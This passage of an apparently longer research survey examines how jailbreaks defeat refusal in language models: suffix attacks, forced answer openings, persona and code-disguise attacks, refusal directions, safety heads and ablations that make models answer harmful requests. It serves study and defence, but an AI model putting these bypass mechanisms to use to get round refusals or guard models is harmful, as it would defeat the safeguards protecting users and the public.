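The results from the two Gemma models support the idea, especially since training the MLP activations did not help them, but the results from the other models don't. Llama barely changed, Qwen3-8B improved on two test sets but got worse on the third, and Qwen3-4B became much less safe. Qwen3-4B had already refused almost everything, so only 65 of 400 candidate prompts were suitable for its training, and 500 training steps on so few prompts may be why it became less safe.

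Even the Gemma results don't isolate the effect of attention patterns. The training adjusted both the matrices that produce queries and keys and those that produce value vectors and head outputs, so it could have changed what the heads copy as well as where they attend. To test the attention explanation, the researchers could have imposed the trained Gemma model's attention patterns on the original model. If refusals returned, the patterns would be responsible.

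### Blocking the attacker's text

Other experiments leave the request alone and block the influence of the text around it. For optimised suffixes, the critical route runs from the suffix to the template tokens, and blocking attention along it turns nearly all successful attacks into refusals. Suffixes that work on many requests also tend to dominate what the attention heads add at the template tokens. The measure of this dominance includes the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Reducing this dominance at least halves the attack success rate, with little loss of ordinary usefulness.

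*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reaches a similar result. An attention sink is a token that receives unusually high attention from later tokens, like the default tokens Elhage and colleagues described. Suffix tokens often become sinks, and weakening their influence reduced attack success by up to 84%. The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations along which refused and accepted requests differ. This suggests that the suffix takes attention from the request and also interferes with refusal.

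Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a different kind of jailbreak, in which the attacker begins the model's answer with words that agree to help, and the model continues from there. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this forced opening lowered refusals from 100% to 3% on 100 harmful requests. Kwon then blocked the first nine tokens the model generated from attending to the forced opening, in every head and layer.

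As a control, Kwon blocked the same total amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt. The random heads in the guard-model experiment were not matched for attention in this way.

| Attention blocked | Refusals | Answers with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the opening, early in the answer | 24% | 18% |
| To the opening, late in the answer | 4% | 53% |
| To the opening, throughout | 29% | 3% |
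| Same amount, to other prompt tokens | 1% | 50% |

The forced opening clearly helped sustain the harmful answer, and its effect came early. Halving the attention to it had no effect, so a weak intervention can fail to detect a real influence. Blocking that attention throughout the answer almost eliminated harmful instructions, but the model refused only 29% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were neither, so harmful content fell much more than refusals recovered.

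Kwon repeated the test on base models, which have had no safety training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, blocking early attention to the opening lowered harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The result was similar in a 7-billion-parameter version. The models therefore depended on the opening mainly because language models continue the text they have started, so the attack can work without a special mechanism that switches safety off.

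Blocking the opening shifted more probability to refusal words in the safety-trained model than in the base model. Safety training seems to give the model a tendency to refuse that takes effect once the opening loses its influence. Kwon's test can't explain how the attack begins, because it doesn't affect the first token the model generates after the opening.

### Less from the request or more from the attacker

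A model might comply because it gets too little information from the request, or because the suffix adds something that works against refusal. Blocking attention to the suffix removes both possible causes at once, as masking the filler did in the guard-model test, so it can't show which one was responsible.

A toy chat model shows how to separate them. One head at the last template token attends to the request, a suffix and some neutral text. The request's value vector pushes towards refusal with strength 2, the suffix's pushes against refusal with strength 2, and the neutral text has no effect. The model refuses if the total push is above zero.

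| Run | Weight on request | Weight on suffix | Push from request | Push from suffix | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.6 | none | 1.2 | none | 1.2 | refuses |
| With suffix | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | complies |
| Suffix blocked | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | refuses |
| Suffix's value vector set to zero | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | refuses |

The suffix halves the attention on the request to 0.3, as attention slipping predicts. But when the suffix's value vector is set to zero, the model refuses even though the attention on the request is still 0.3. So the suffix's value vector turns the refusal into compliance. If refusal instead required a total above 0.8, the model would comply even with that vector set to zero, and the lost attention would be enough to explain the failure.

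Hu and colleagues' ratio would be 0.5 with either threshold, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Norm-weighted attention can't either, because it doesn't show the direction of the suffix's effect. In a real model, setting the suffix's value vectors to zero while holding the attention weights fixed would distinguish them. The opposite test would restore the request's original share of attention but leave the suffix's contribution unchanged. The weights would no longer add up to 1, so the researcher would have to add the request's extra contribution directly to the head's output.

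Existing intervention experiments suggest that the attacker's influence explains compliance better than lost attention to the request does. In Kwon's experiment, freeing the same amount of attention by blocking other prompt tokens did not restore refusals, although this control may have blocked parts of the request itself. The suffix results also support this explanation, because dampening the suffix's contribution makes the attack less successful and the sinks act on the refusal direction. Lost attention could still contribute, because none of these experiments restored attention to the request without changing something else.

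The answer probably also depends on the type of jailbreak. An optimised suffix is short, sits in a known position and seems to work mainly through one route, so blocking that route is effective. A role-play wrapper surrounds the request with ordinary language, and its effects run through several heads and at least one MLP. A forced opening makes the model begin its answer with the attacker's words, and attention to the request may have little to do with what follows. An engineer who finds low attention to the request in one successful jailbreak should therefore check failed attempts with the same wrapper before trying to raise that attention. The next step is to test whether the attacker's text still works when its value vectors are set to zero and attention to the request stays low.

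## Was the harmful content missed, or recognised and not acted on?

A guard model that labels a threat "safe" may not have recognised the threat, or may have recognised it but not acted on it. An engineer who says the model missed the threat assumes the first explanation, which is a claim about what the model's activations contain. Attention weights can't settle that claim because they don't show what information an attention head copied.

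### Reading harm from activations

To find out what activations contain, researchers train probes. They run the model on harmful and harmless texts, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. An even simpler method uses the difference between the two average activations:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

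The dot product of a new activation with $r$ measures how far it lies towards the harmful side. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the direction $r$ is (1, 0). A text with the activation (2.6, 4) then scores 2.6, close to the harmful average's score of 3.

Researchers can also add such a direction to the activations, or remove it, and see how the output changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calculated a refusal direction from a small set of harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But chat models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction calculated from these two groups could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

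### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's hidden states for the harmful requests it answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, just before the answer, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

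Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this test can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the only allowed answers. The table shows the typical results.

| Request | Unchanged model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
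| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. It doesn't simply favour agreeable words, because adding it had also caused refusals. The refusal direction produced "No" in both rows, even where "No" meant calling a harmful request harmless. Commenting on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction mainly produces refusal words, and agreed that models may or may not have a deeper concept of declining.

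Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that uses the harmfulness signal. It was 75% accurate on persuasion jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

Other jailbreaks do weaken the harm signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions for three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, in a late layer where the directions are almost unrelated.

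| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | high | low | high |
| Automated rewriting | low | high | high |
| Disguising the request as code | low | low | moderate |

Only the persona attack clearly fits "recognised and not acted on". In the code attack, the model apparently did not recognise the harm before it began to answer. The rewriting attack is puzzling because the model complied even though its refusal signal was high, so that signal alone can't determine whether the model refuses.

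Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that models recognise harmful content while they are producing it. By then, however, the model's input includes its own harmful text, which may be much plainer than the disguised request. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which may exaggerate the recovery.

They then trained models to raise both signals together. For a harmful prompt, the training loss included

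$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions. The model incurs a penalty whenever either falls below $m$. A similar term applied to the answer. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data.

| Measure | Model | Before | Refusal training | HARC |
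|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | Llama | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Average attack success | Qwen | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Success of the code attack | Llama | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Success of the code attack | Qwen | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | Llama | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | Qwen | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training alone achieved at least three-quarters of the fall in average attack success. HARC wrongly refused far fewer harmless prompts, which may be because it also penalised changes to the model's behaviour on such prompts. HARC helped least against the code attack, which fits the idea that training can link recognition to refusal only where the model recognises the harmful content.

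An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested, which suggests that the models partly missed the harm. But the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not the most successful ones. The study also checked its harm direction by showing that it could induce refusals, but the refusal direction can do this too, so the check does not distinguish between them.

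### Heads that stop supporting refusal

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* traces the refusal signal to individual attention heads. The researchers took a refusal direction from a middle layer and followed it backwards through the value and output matrices of earlier heads to score how strongly each head's output supports refusal. They compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the refused requests, which the model answered. Because successful attacks were rare, about 10,000 attempts yielded 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

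In Llama-3, 21 of the 416 attention heads the researchers examined supported refusal less under attack, and over 60% of these were in the first four layers. Another 17, mostly in middle layers, supported it more. Llama-2 showed a similar split. Under attack, the average size of the signal in the middle layers fell to 72% of its normal level in Llama-3 and 56% in Llama-2. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks can bypass a model's internal signs of harm without erasing them.

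They then divided each head's score among the input tokens. A token's contribution is its attention weight times how far its value vector points towards refusal, compared with harmless inputs. The tokens of the harmful request contributed about equally to the heads that lost support for refusal and those that gained it, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The two groups differed in the contribution from the attacker's added text, which had a median of about −1.5 in the first group and +1.5 in the second.

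The opposite signs arise partly because the researchers grouped the heads by whether an attack lowered or raised their scores. The small contribution of the request itself is more revealing and makes the conclusion less certain. If the surviving signal comes mainly from the attacker's text, the middle-layer heads may be responding to the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. Placing harmless requests in the same text would help to separate these explanations. The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty, because the direction for Llama-3 came from layer 12, and Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike at about that depth.

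To test whether the first group matters, the researchers took harmful requests that the models normally refuse and changed the output of selected heads at the end of the request:

$$o' = o - 0.8\,r_{\text{head}}$$

Here $o$ is the head's output and $r_{\text{head}}$ is the refusal direction traced back to that head. The models had answered almost none of these requests before the change.

| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B answers | Llama-2-7B answers |
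|---|---|---|
| 8 heads that attacks suppress | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All such heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Equal number of random heads (21 and 20) | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Weakening the refusal signal in a few heads is therefore enough to make the model comply, though real attacks may also work in other ways. The control used the same number of heads, chosen at random. Matching them by layer as well would make the control stricter, because a change in the first layers affects every later layer.

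This intervention subtracts a refusal component, so it would push against refusal even if the head had contributed nothing. The paper calls it an ablation, but an ablation would remove the head's output. The intervention also doesn't edit any attention weights, so it tests the heads' outputs rather than their attention patterns and can't show that an attack works by moving their attention.

The same subtraction in the heads that became more active under attack reduced the middle-layer signal by only 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. Most of that signal must therefore come from other sources, possibly including MLPs, which the study did not examine.

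The researchers also built a detector from the signals that best separated harmful from harmless examples, including signals from many heads outside these two groups. When each refusal was counted as a verdict of "harmful", Gemma-2B's average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items) across ten benchmarks was 0.470. The detector raised it to 0.853, though one benchmark supplied about 40% of the items and 70% of the gain. Gemma-2B clearly answers many harmful requests that its activations distinguish from harmless ones, but the detector could be using differences in wording.

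### A refusal signal that disappears before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain of thought. Safer models showed little or no drop.

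Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse. But the score may partly reflect recognition of harm, because the refusals in the probe's training data all came from harmful requests and the other examples came from ordinary chats. In either case, the models had information that should have led to a refusal, and they did not act on it.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each head's output separately. A small share of heads pushed strongly against refusal. Setting the outputs of 3% of heads to zero lowered attack success below 10%. This also changes the heads' outputs, not their attention patterns. They caution that the intervention may harm other abilities and that self-repair limits its effect. Removing many heads can also make the text collapse, they note, and a garbled answer would count as a failed attack.

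They also fine-tuned two models on the 700 training examples with the largest drops in the refusal score. Attack success on plain harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. The small amount of training needed fits the idea that the models already recognised the harm, but 700 random examples might have worked as well.

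### Readable information and used information

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later layers may never use a signal that a probe finds, so the signal may play no part in the model's behaviour. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with harm, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

Wang, Wei and colleagues showed in *False Sense of Security* (2025) that harm probes often learn such shortcuts. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data, but one probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected only 29% of harmful requests from another dataset. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy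 rose to between 83% and 100%.

The same problem could affect *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026), which used probes to detect harmful content from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with F1 scores of 83% to 99%. The paper trained and tested each probe on parts of the same dataset. Each probe was also a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so some of the detection may have come from the probe's own computation rather than from Llama's.

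Even when a direction affects a model's behaviour, much of the information a probe reads from it may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features and removed groups of them while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The gap in flipped answers was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

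A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from object tokens, but patching those tokens didn't change the answer. In middle layers, patching object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. So if a probe finds no sign of harmful content in a guard model's activations, that doesn't prove the model missed it.

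One reply to the objection is to intervene on the direction that a probe finds, as Zhao and colleagues did when they reversed models' answers about harm. Another is that if a model recognised the harmful content and didn't act on it, we would expect to find an unused signal in the failed runs, so finding one doesn't refute that explanation. But the signal should count as recognition only if the model uses it in the runs that succeed. Otherwise a model would "recognise" every threat it receives, because the threat can always be read from the input.

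### The missing test for guard models

On long inputs, Chen and colleagues measured attention, margins and verdicts at the decision token, but did not test whether the activations there still contained a sign of harm. Their masking experiment can't show whether guard models that recognise a threat when it appears alone also recognised it in the full document.

In these models, tokens attend only backwards, so a threat at the start of a file produces the same activations at its own tokens whether the file has 200 words or 20,000. Yet WildGuard caught almost no harmful text at any position, including the beginning, in inputs of about 8,000 to 16,000 words. If WildGuard read the whole input, it processed the harmful text at the beginning just as it would in a short file, and the failure happened after that point.

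A probe for harm could narrow down where the failure occurred. The engineer would train it on short files that the guard model labels correctly, then apply it to long files in which the model failed to flag the threat. The harmful and harmless training examples should share phrasing and alarming words, so that the probe can't rely on either. At the decision token, the probe should read middle layers, because the last layers may show only the verdict the model is about to give.

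| Harm readable at the threat | Harm readable at the decision token | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model did not recognise the threat |
| Yes | No | The information did not reach the decision token |
| Yes | Yes | Later layers did not turn it into "unsafe" |

Only the second row suggests that attention caused the failure, and even there the heads may have attended to the threat but copied the wrong information. To check that the model uses the signal, the engineer would also have to remove the harm direction at the decision token in short files and see whether the model starts to miss threats. If it does, the engineer could raise the signal in the long file to its short-file level. If the model's answer then changed to "unsafe", that would suggest the signal had been too weak, whereas if it stayed "safe", that would suggest the failure was in later layers.

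## Do the attention heads singled out as safety heads carry refusal?

A chat model that recognises a harmful request still has to refuse it. Several studies trace refusal to a small number of attention heads, often called safety heads, because models answer harmful requests when researchers disable these heads. If a few heads did carry refusal, an engineer could check only those heads after each jailbreak. But disabling a head can stop refusal even if the head doesn't carry it. The head might supply information that later layers need, or disabling it might disturb the model so much that refusal fails along with other behaviours.

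### Scoring heads by the effect of disabling them

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, gave the claim its early form. For each harmful request $x$ and each head $h$, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the head:

$$\text{score}(h) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{-h}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

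The score is zero if disabling the head changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities with and without the head differ more. Models start most refusals with the same few words, so Zhou and colleagues took a large change as a sign of compliance. A large change could also mean that the model was producing nonsense, so they then let it write out its answers.

Disabling the highest-scoring head raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna, which comes from the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. Disabling each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn made almost no difference for most of them, so the effect is specific to a few heads. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little.

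The size of the effect depends on the setup. The 64% comes from a plain question-and-answer layout that Llama-2's safety training did not use. With the official chat format and a system prompt, the share of answers counted as harmful rose from zero to a little over 30%. A script counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, unless it was very short or repetitive. When the researchers disabled more than about three heads, the share fell again because the model began to write nonsense.

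Zhou and colleagues disabled heads either by forcing them to spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens or by shrinking their output almost to zero. They chose heads either for a whole dataset or separately for each request. The table gives the average rise in Llama-2's harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests when they disabled one to five heads.

| Heads chosen for | Method | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
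|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | Even attention | +68 points | +63 points |
| Whole dataset | Output near zero | +2 points | 0 points |
| Each request | Even attention | +46 points | +50 points |
| Each request | Output near zero | +22 points | +30 points |

They conclude that safety heads pick out the harmful part of a request, which a head with even attention can't do. But if refusal depended on what such a head normally adds, removing its output should also have stopped the model from refusing. They ranked heads separately for each method and the two top-ten lists barely overlapped, so the rows mostly compare different heads. Even so, the search based on removing outputs should have found any head whose output was necessary for refusal.

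One suggested explanation is that redundancy hides the effect of removing a head's output. Another possibility is that making a head's attention even causes it to add something harmful. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a default token that adds nothing, and the rest to 19 other tokens whose value vectors each add 2 in the same direction. The head adds only 0.1, so removing its output has little effect. Spreading its attention evenly makes it add 1.9, which could disrupt every later layer. Measuring the size of the head's output before and after the change would show whether this happens in Llama-2.

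Another of their experiments suggests that much of refusal lies outside the heads. They replaced all of the chat model's attention parameters with those of its base model, which had no safety training, and the combined model stayed about as safe as the chat model. The heads' ability to find relevant information therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining. The effects of safety training must be largely in the other parameters, most of which belong to the MLPs.

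### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads that write the refusal signal. They calculated a refusal direction $r$ and scored each head by the size of its output $o_h$ along that direction at the last input token:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For each of 50 harmful requests, researchers removed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, up to 200 at a time, and used a guard model to judge the answers. Removing a moderate number of heads made all four chat models much more harmful. Mostly the same heads ranked highest for every request.

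Because the score uses an absolute value, the list may mix heads that support refusal with heads that oppose it. A head that adds −3 along the refusal direction ranks above one that adds +2, although removing the first should make refusal more likely. Yin and colleagues found some heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models.

Huang and colleagues also report no comparison with random heads. This matters because they removed up to a fifth of all heads in three of the models and up to a quarter in the fourth. With around 200 heads removed, the answers became very short or incoherent. In one model, Qwen, the share of answers saying it did not understand the request rose from zero with 50 heads removed to 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. The guard model would probably have judged these answers harmless, although they showed confusion rather than refusal.

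They then tried to make refusal depend on more heads. They fine-tuned each model on its own answers to 256 harmful requests and to ordinary instructions, and switched off a random half of the heads whenever the model trained on a harmful request. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed the top-ranked heads. Attacks that had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time now succeeded at most 2% of the time in three models and up to 21% in the fourth. The refusal rate for harmless requests changed by less than 3 percentage points.

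The slower rise suggests that training can change how many heads refusal depends on. But Huang and colleagues compared the new models only with the originals, so their results don't show that spreading refusal over more heads stopped the attacks. Fine-tuning on the same examples without switching off any heads might also have stopped many of the attacks.

They also found that jailbreaks lower the combined scores of the top eight heads, and concluded that attacks work by bypassing these heads. But if an attack weakened the model's recognition of harm in an earlier layer, these heads would also write less refusal signal. Restoring the heads' normal outputs during an attack would test whether the weaker signal causes the model to comply.

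### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning span

Zhou and Huang chose heads without using attention patterns, whereas Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, started from the patterns. They studied Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers or skip that step. It gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on, compared with 15.4% with reasoning off. When reasoning is off, the prompt still contains the two markers that normally enclose the reasoning, with only blank space between them.

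Yan and colleagues looked at the attention weights from the last input token, just before the answer. Some heads attended strongly to the blank when reasoning was off, and to the word that opens the model's turn when reasoning was on. They proposed that these heads help the model refuse by drawing attention away from reasoning that might justify an answer. They then removed the heads and compared the effect with that of removing random heads.

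Removing the chosen heads lowered the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. The signal came from a probe that compared harmful requests the model had refused with harmful requests it had answered, so it should reflect refusal and not just harm. The experiment measured probe scores, not the model's answers, although Yan and colleagues describe the result as a fall in refusal rates.

The location of the fall also weakens their explanation. They report the fall at the blank, and a token's activations can't depend on how later tokens attend to it. So the attention used to single out these heads, from the end of the prompt back to the blank, can't have caused the fall. The heads must have been doing something else at the blank or before it. To test the proposed role, the researchers would have to block only the attention from the end of the prompt to the blank and count refusals.

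### Refusal in models with little or no attention

Kwon found no single direction or component that gave clean control over refusal, and describes the decision as distributed.

Models that rely on mechanisms other than attention to move information between tokens provide further evidence against the idea that attention heads carry refusal. A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention and instead updates a running summary of the text at each token. Zamba2 is a hybrid built mostly from Mamba layers, with an attention block at regular intervals.

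In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) took a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B and rotated it to fit the activations of other models. They then removed it from the output of one type of layer and measured how often those models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. As a control, they did the same with a random direction.

| Model | Where the direction was removed | Unchanged model | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
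|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2 (hybrid) | Attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid) | Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba (no attention) | Mamba output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |

Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads but can still refuse, using a direction that corresponds to the one in Llama. In Zamba2, most of the refusal signal seems to enter through the Mamba layers. Bosco and Srinivasan consider the small effect at the attention output inconclusive because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

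Zamba2 has more Mamba layers than attention blocks, so removing a direction from all the Mamba outputs is a larger intervention. Removing the random direction also did more damage there, as a larger intervention would be expected to, though 93.3% is still far above 22.8%. Because the experiment removed a direction from the combined output of each attention block, it can't rule out that one head inside a block supplies information that the Mamba layers later turn into refusal.

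Removing attention's contribution did little, but strengthening the direction at Zamba2's attention output during one type of jailbreak cut successful attacks from 31.7% to zero. Strengthening it at the Mamba output cut them to 5.0%. Attention could thus be sufficient to restore refusal. But restoring refusal at a particular site is weak evidence that refusal normally comes from there. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, adding the same direction with the same strength left 6.0% of attacks successful whether it was added to the layer's output or to the residual stream.

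### Refusing because of harm and refusing because of ignorance

A head that supports refusal may not be specific to safety. Chat models also refuse when they don't know the answer, for instance when asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contained one request the model should refuse for safety, one it should refuse for lack of knowledge, and a similar but answerable version of each.

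For each kind of refusal, the average difference in activations between the refused requests and their answerable versions gives a direction. In six models, the cosine similarity of the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. The component they share promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "sure". Differences between the two kinds became pronounced only in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words about law and privacy.

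A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the component the two share, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later judgement about whether the question has an answer.

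These results make Huang and colleagues' ranking harder to interpret. Their refusal direction came from harmful and harmless requests, so it probably includes the shared component. A head that writes "sorry" for any reason could therefore rank as a safety head. Researchers could test this by removing the same heads and asking the model about invented people. If the model started making up phone numbers, the heads would support declining in general.

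Son and colleagues also removed the ten heads that contributed most to the part of the direction specific to knowledge refusals. This reduced activations along that direction much more than removing random heads did. However, the test measured only activations, so it doesn't show that the model would have answered.

### When the model has to answer with a letter

The same model can refuse a question in one format and answer it in another. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Without the answer options, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the questions and Qwen3-8B about 1%. When told to reply with only a letter, both almost always answered, even on questions they had refused. The instruction caused the change. In Llama, adding it to questions the model usually refused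 lowered the probability of "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals, from about 0.5 to 0.05.

The researchers ranked heads by how much each raised the scores of the four answer letters, then ablated the top ten. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. They conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusal. In Qwen3, the letters were much harder to suppress, and refusal did not return.

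In Llama, the four letters and "I" might compete only in the final step, when the model converts its scores into probabilities. If the letters together have a probability of 0.99 and "I" has 0.0075, lowering every letter's score by 2 raises "I" to about 0.052, even if nothing strengthens the refusal signal. The increase would then show only that the heads had promoted the letters.

The order of the layers supports this reading. The heads that Epifantsev and colleagues ablated were in roughly layers 24 to 31, but the correct letter was already becoming likely in layers 15 to 18. By layer 11, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.035 when the model had to give a letter, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions without options. Heads in layer 24 or later can't have caused a difference in layer 11, so something earlier must have weakened refusal.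 The ablated heads probably helped to put the chosen letter into the output.

Even a probability of 0.05 leaves a letter as the most likely answer. The experiment also did not check what would follow "I". Refusals begin with "I" when the model answers freely, but after an ablation the same word might begin "I think the answer is".

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

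| Study | Heads or site chosen by | Intervention | Models | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Effect of disabling the head | Even attention, or output near zero | Llama-2, Vicuna | Answers without refusal phrases | Every head disabled singly |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of output along the refusal direction | Outputs removed | Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen, Qwen2 | Answers judged harmful by a guard model | None |
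| Yan and colleagues | Attention to the empty reasoning span | Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Probe score | Random heads |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Type of layer | Refusal direction removed | Zamba2, Falcon-Mamba and others | Answers judged unsafe by a guard model | Random direction |
| Son and colleagues | Contribution to the knowledge-specific direction | Heads removed | Tuned Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 | Activation along that direction | Random heads |
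| Epifantsev and colleagues | Contribution to the answer letters | Outputs set to zero or an average | Llama-3.1, Qwen3 | Probability of "I" | Random heads from the same layers |

The studies disagree most clearly about where safety heads are. Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found them in middle and later layers. Both studied Llama-2, so a difference between models can't be the reason, and the disagreement probably comes from how they chose heads. Zhou's score is based on disabling heads. Disabling an early head can change everything that follows, so the score can pick out a head that adds no refusal signal itself. Huang's score measures only what a head adds directly along the refusal direction, so it would miss such a head. Both lists could be right if early heads supply information about the request and later heads help express the refusal.

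Differences in ablation method matter at least as much. Zhou's claim that a single head can be critical in Llama-2 rests on forcing the head to attend evenly to all tokens. The effect nearly disappears when the head's output is shrunk instead. Redundancy and self-repair could reconcile Zhou's result with Kwon's, since other heads may make up for a missing output but fail to correct a misleading one. The per-request results fit this explanation, because shrinking one head's output raised the rate of harmful answers by only 3 to 7 points, while shrinking several heads' outputs raised it by up to 45.

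Models also seem to differ in how much they rely on particular heads. Using the same method on both models, Epifantsev and colleagues found a clear effect in Llama and none in Qwen3, although Qwen3 had refused far fewer questions to begin with. Fine-tuning changed how quickly refusal failed in Huang's models, so a short list of a model's safety heads may be wrong for its next version.

Some of the disagreement is hard to assess because of how the studies measured outcomes. Yan and Son measured signals inside the model, and neither of their head experiments shows that a model stopped refusing. Zhou and Huang examined the models' answers, but both methods they used to judge them could misclassify confused replies.

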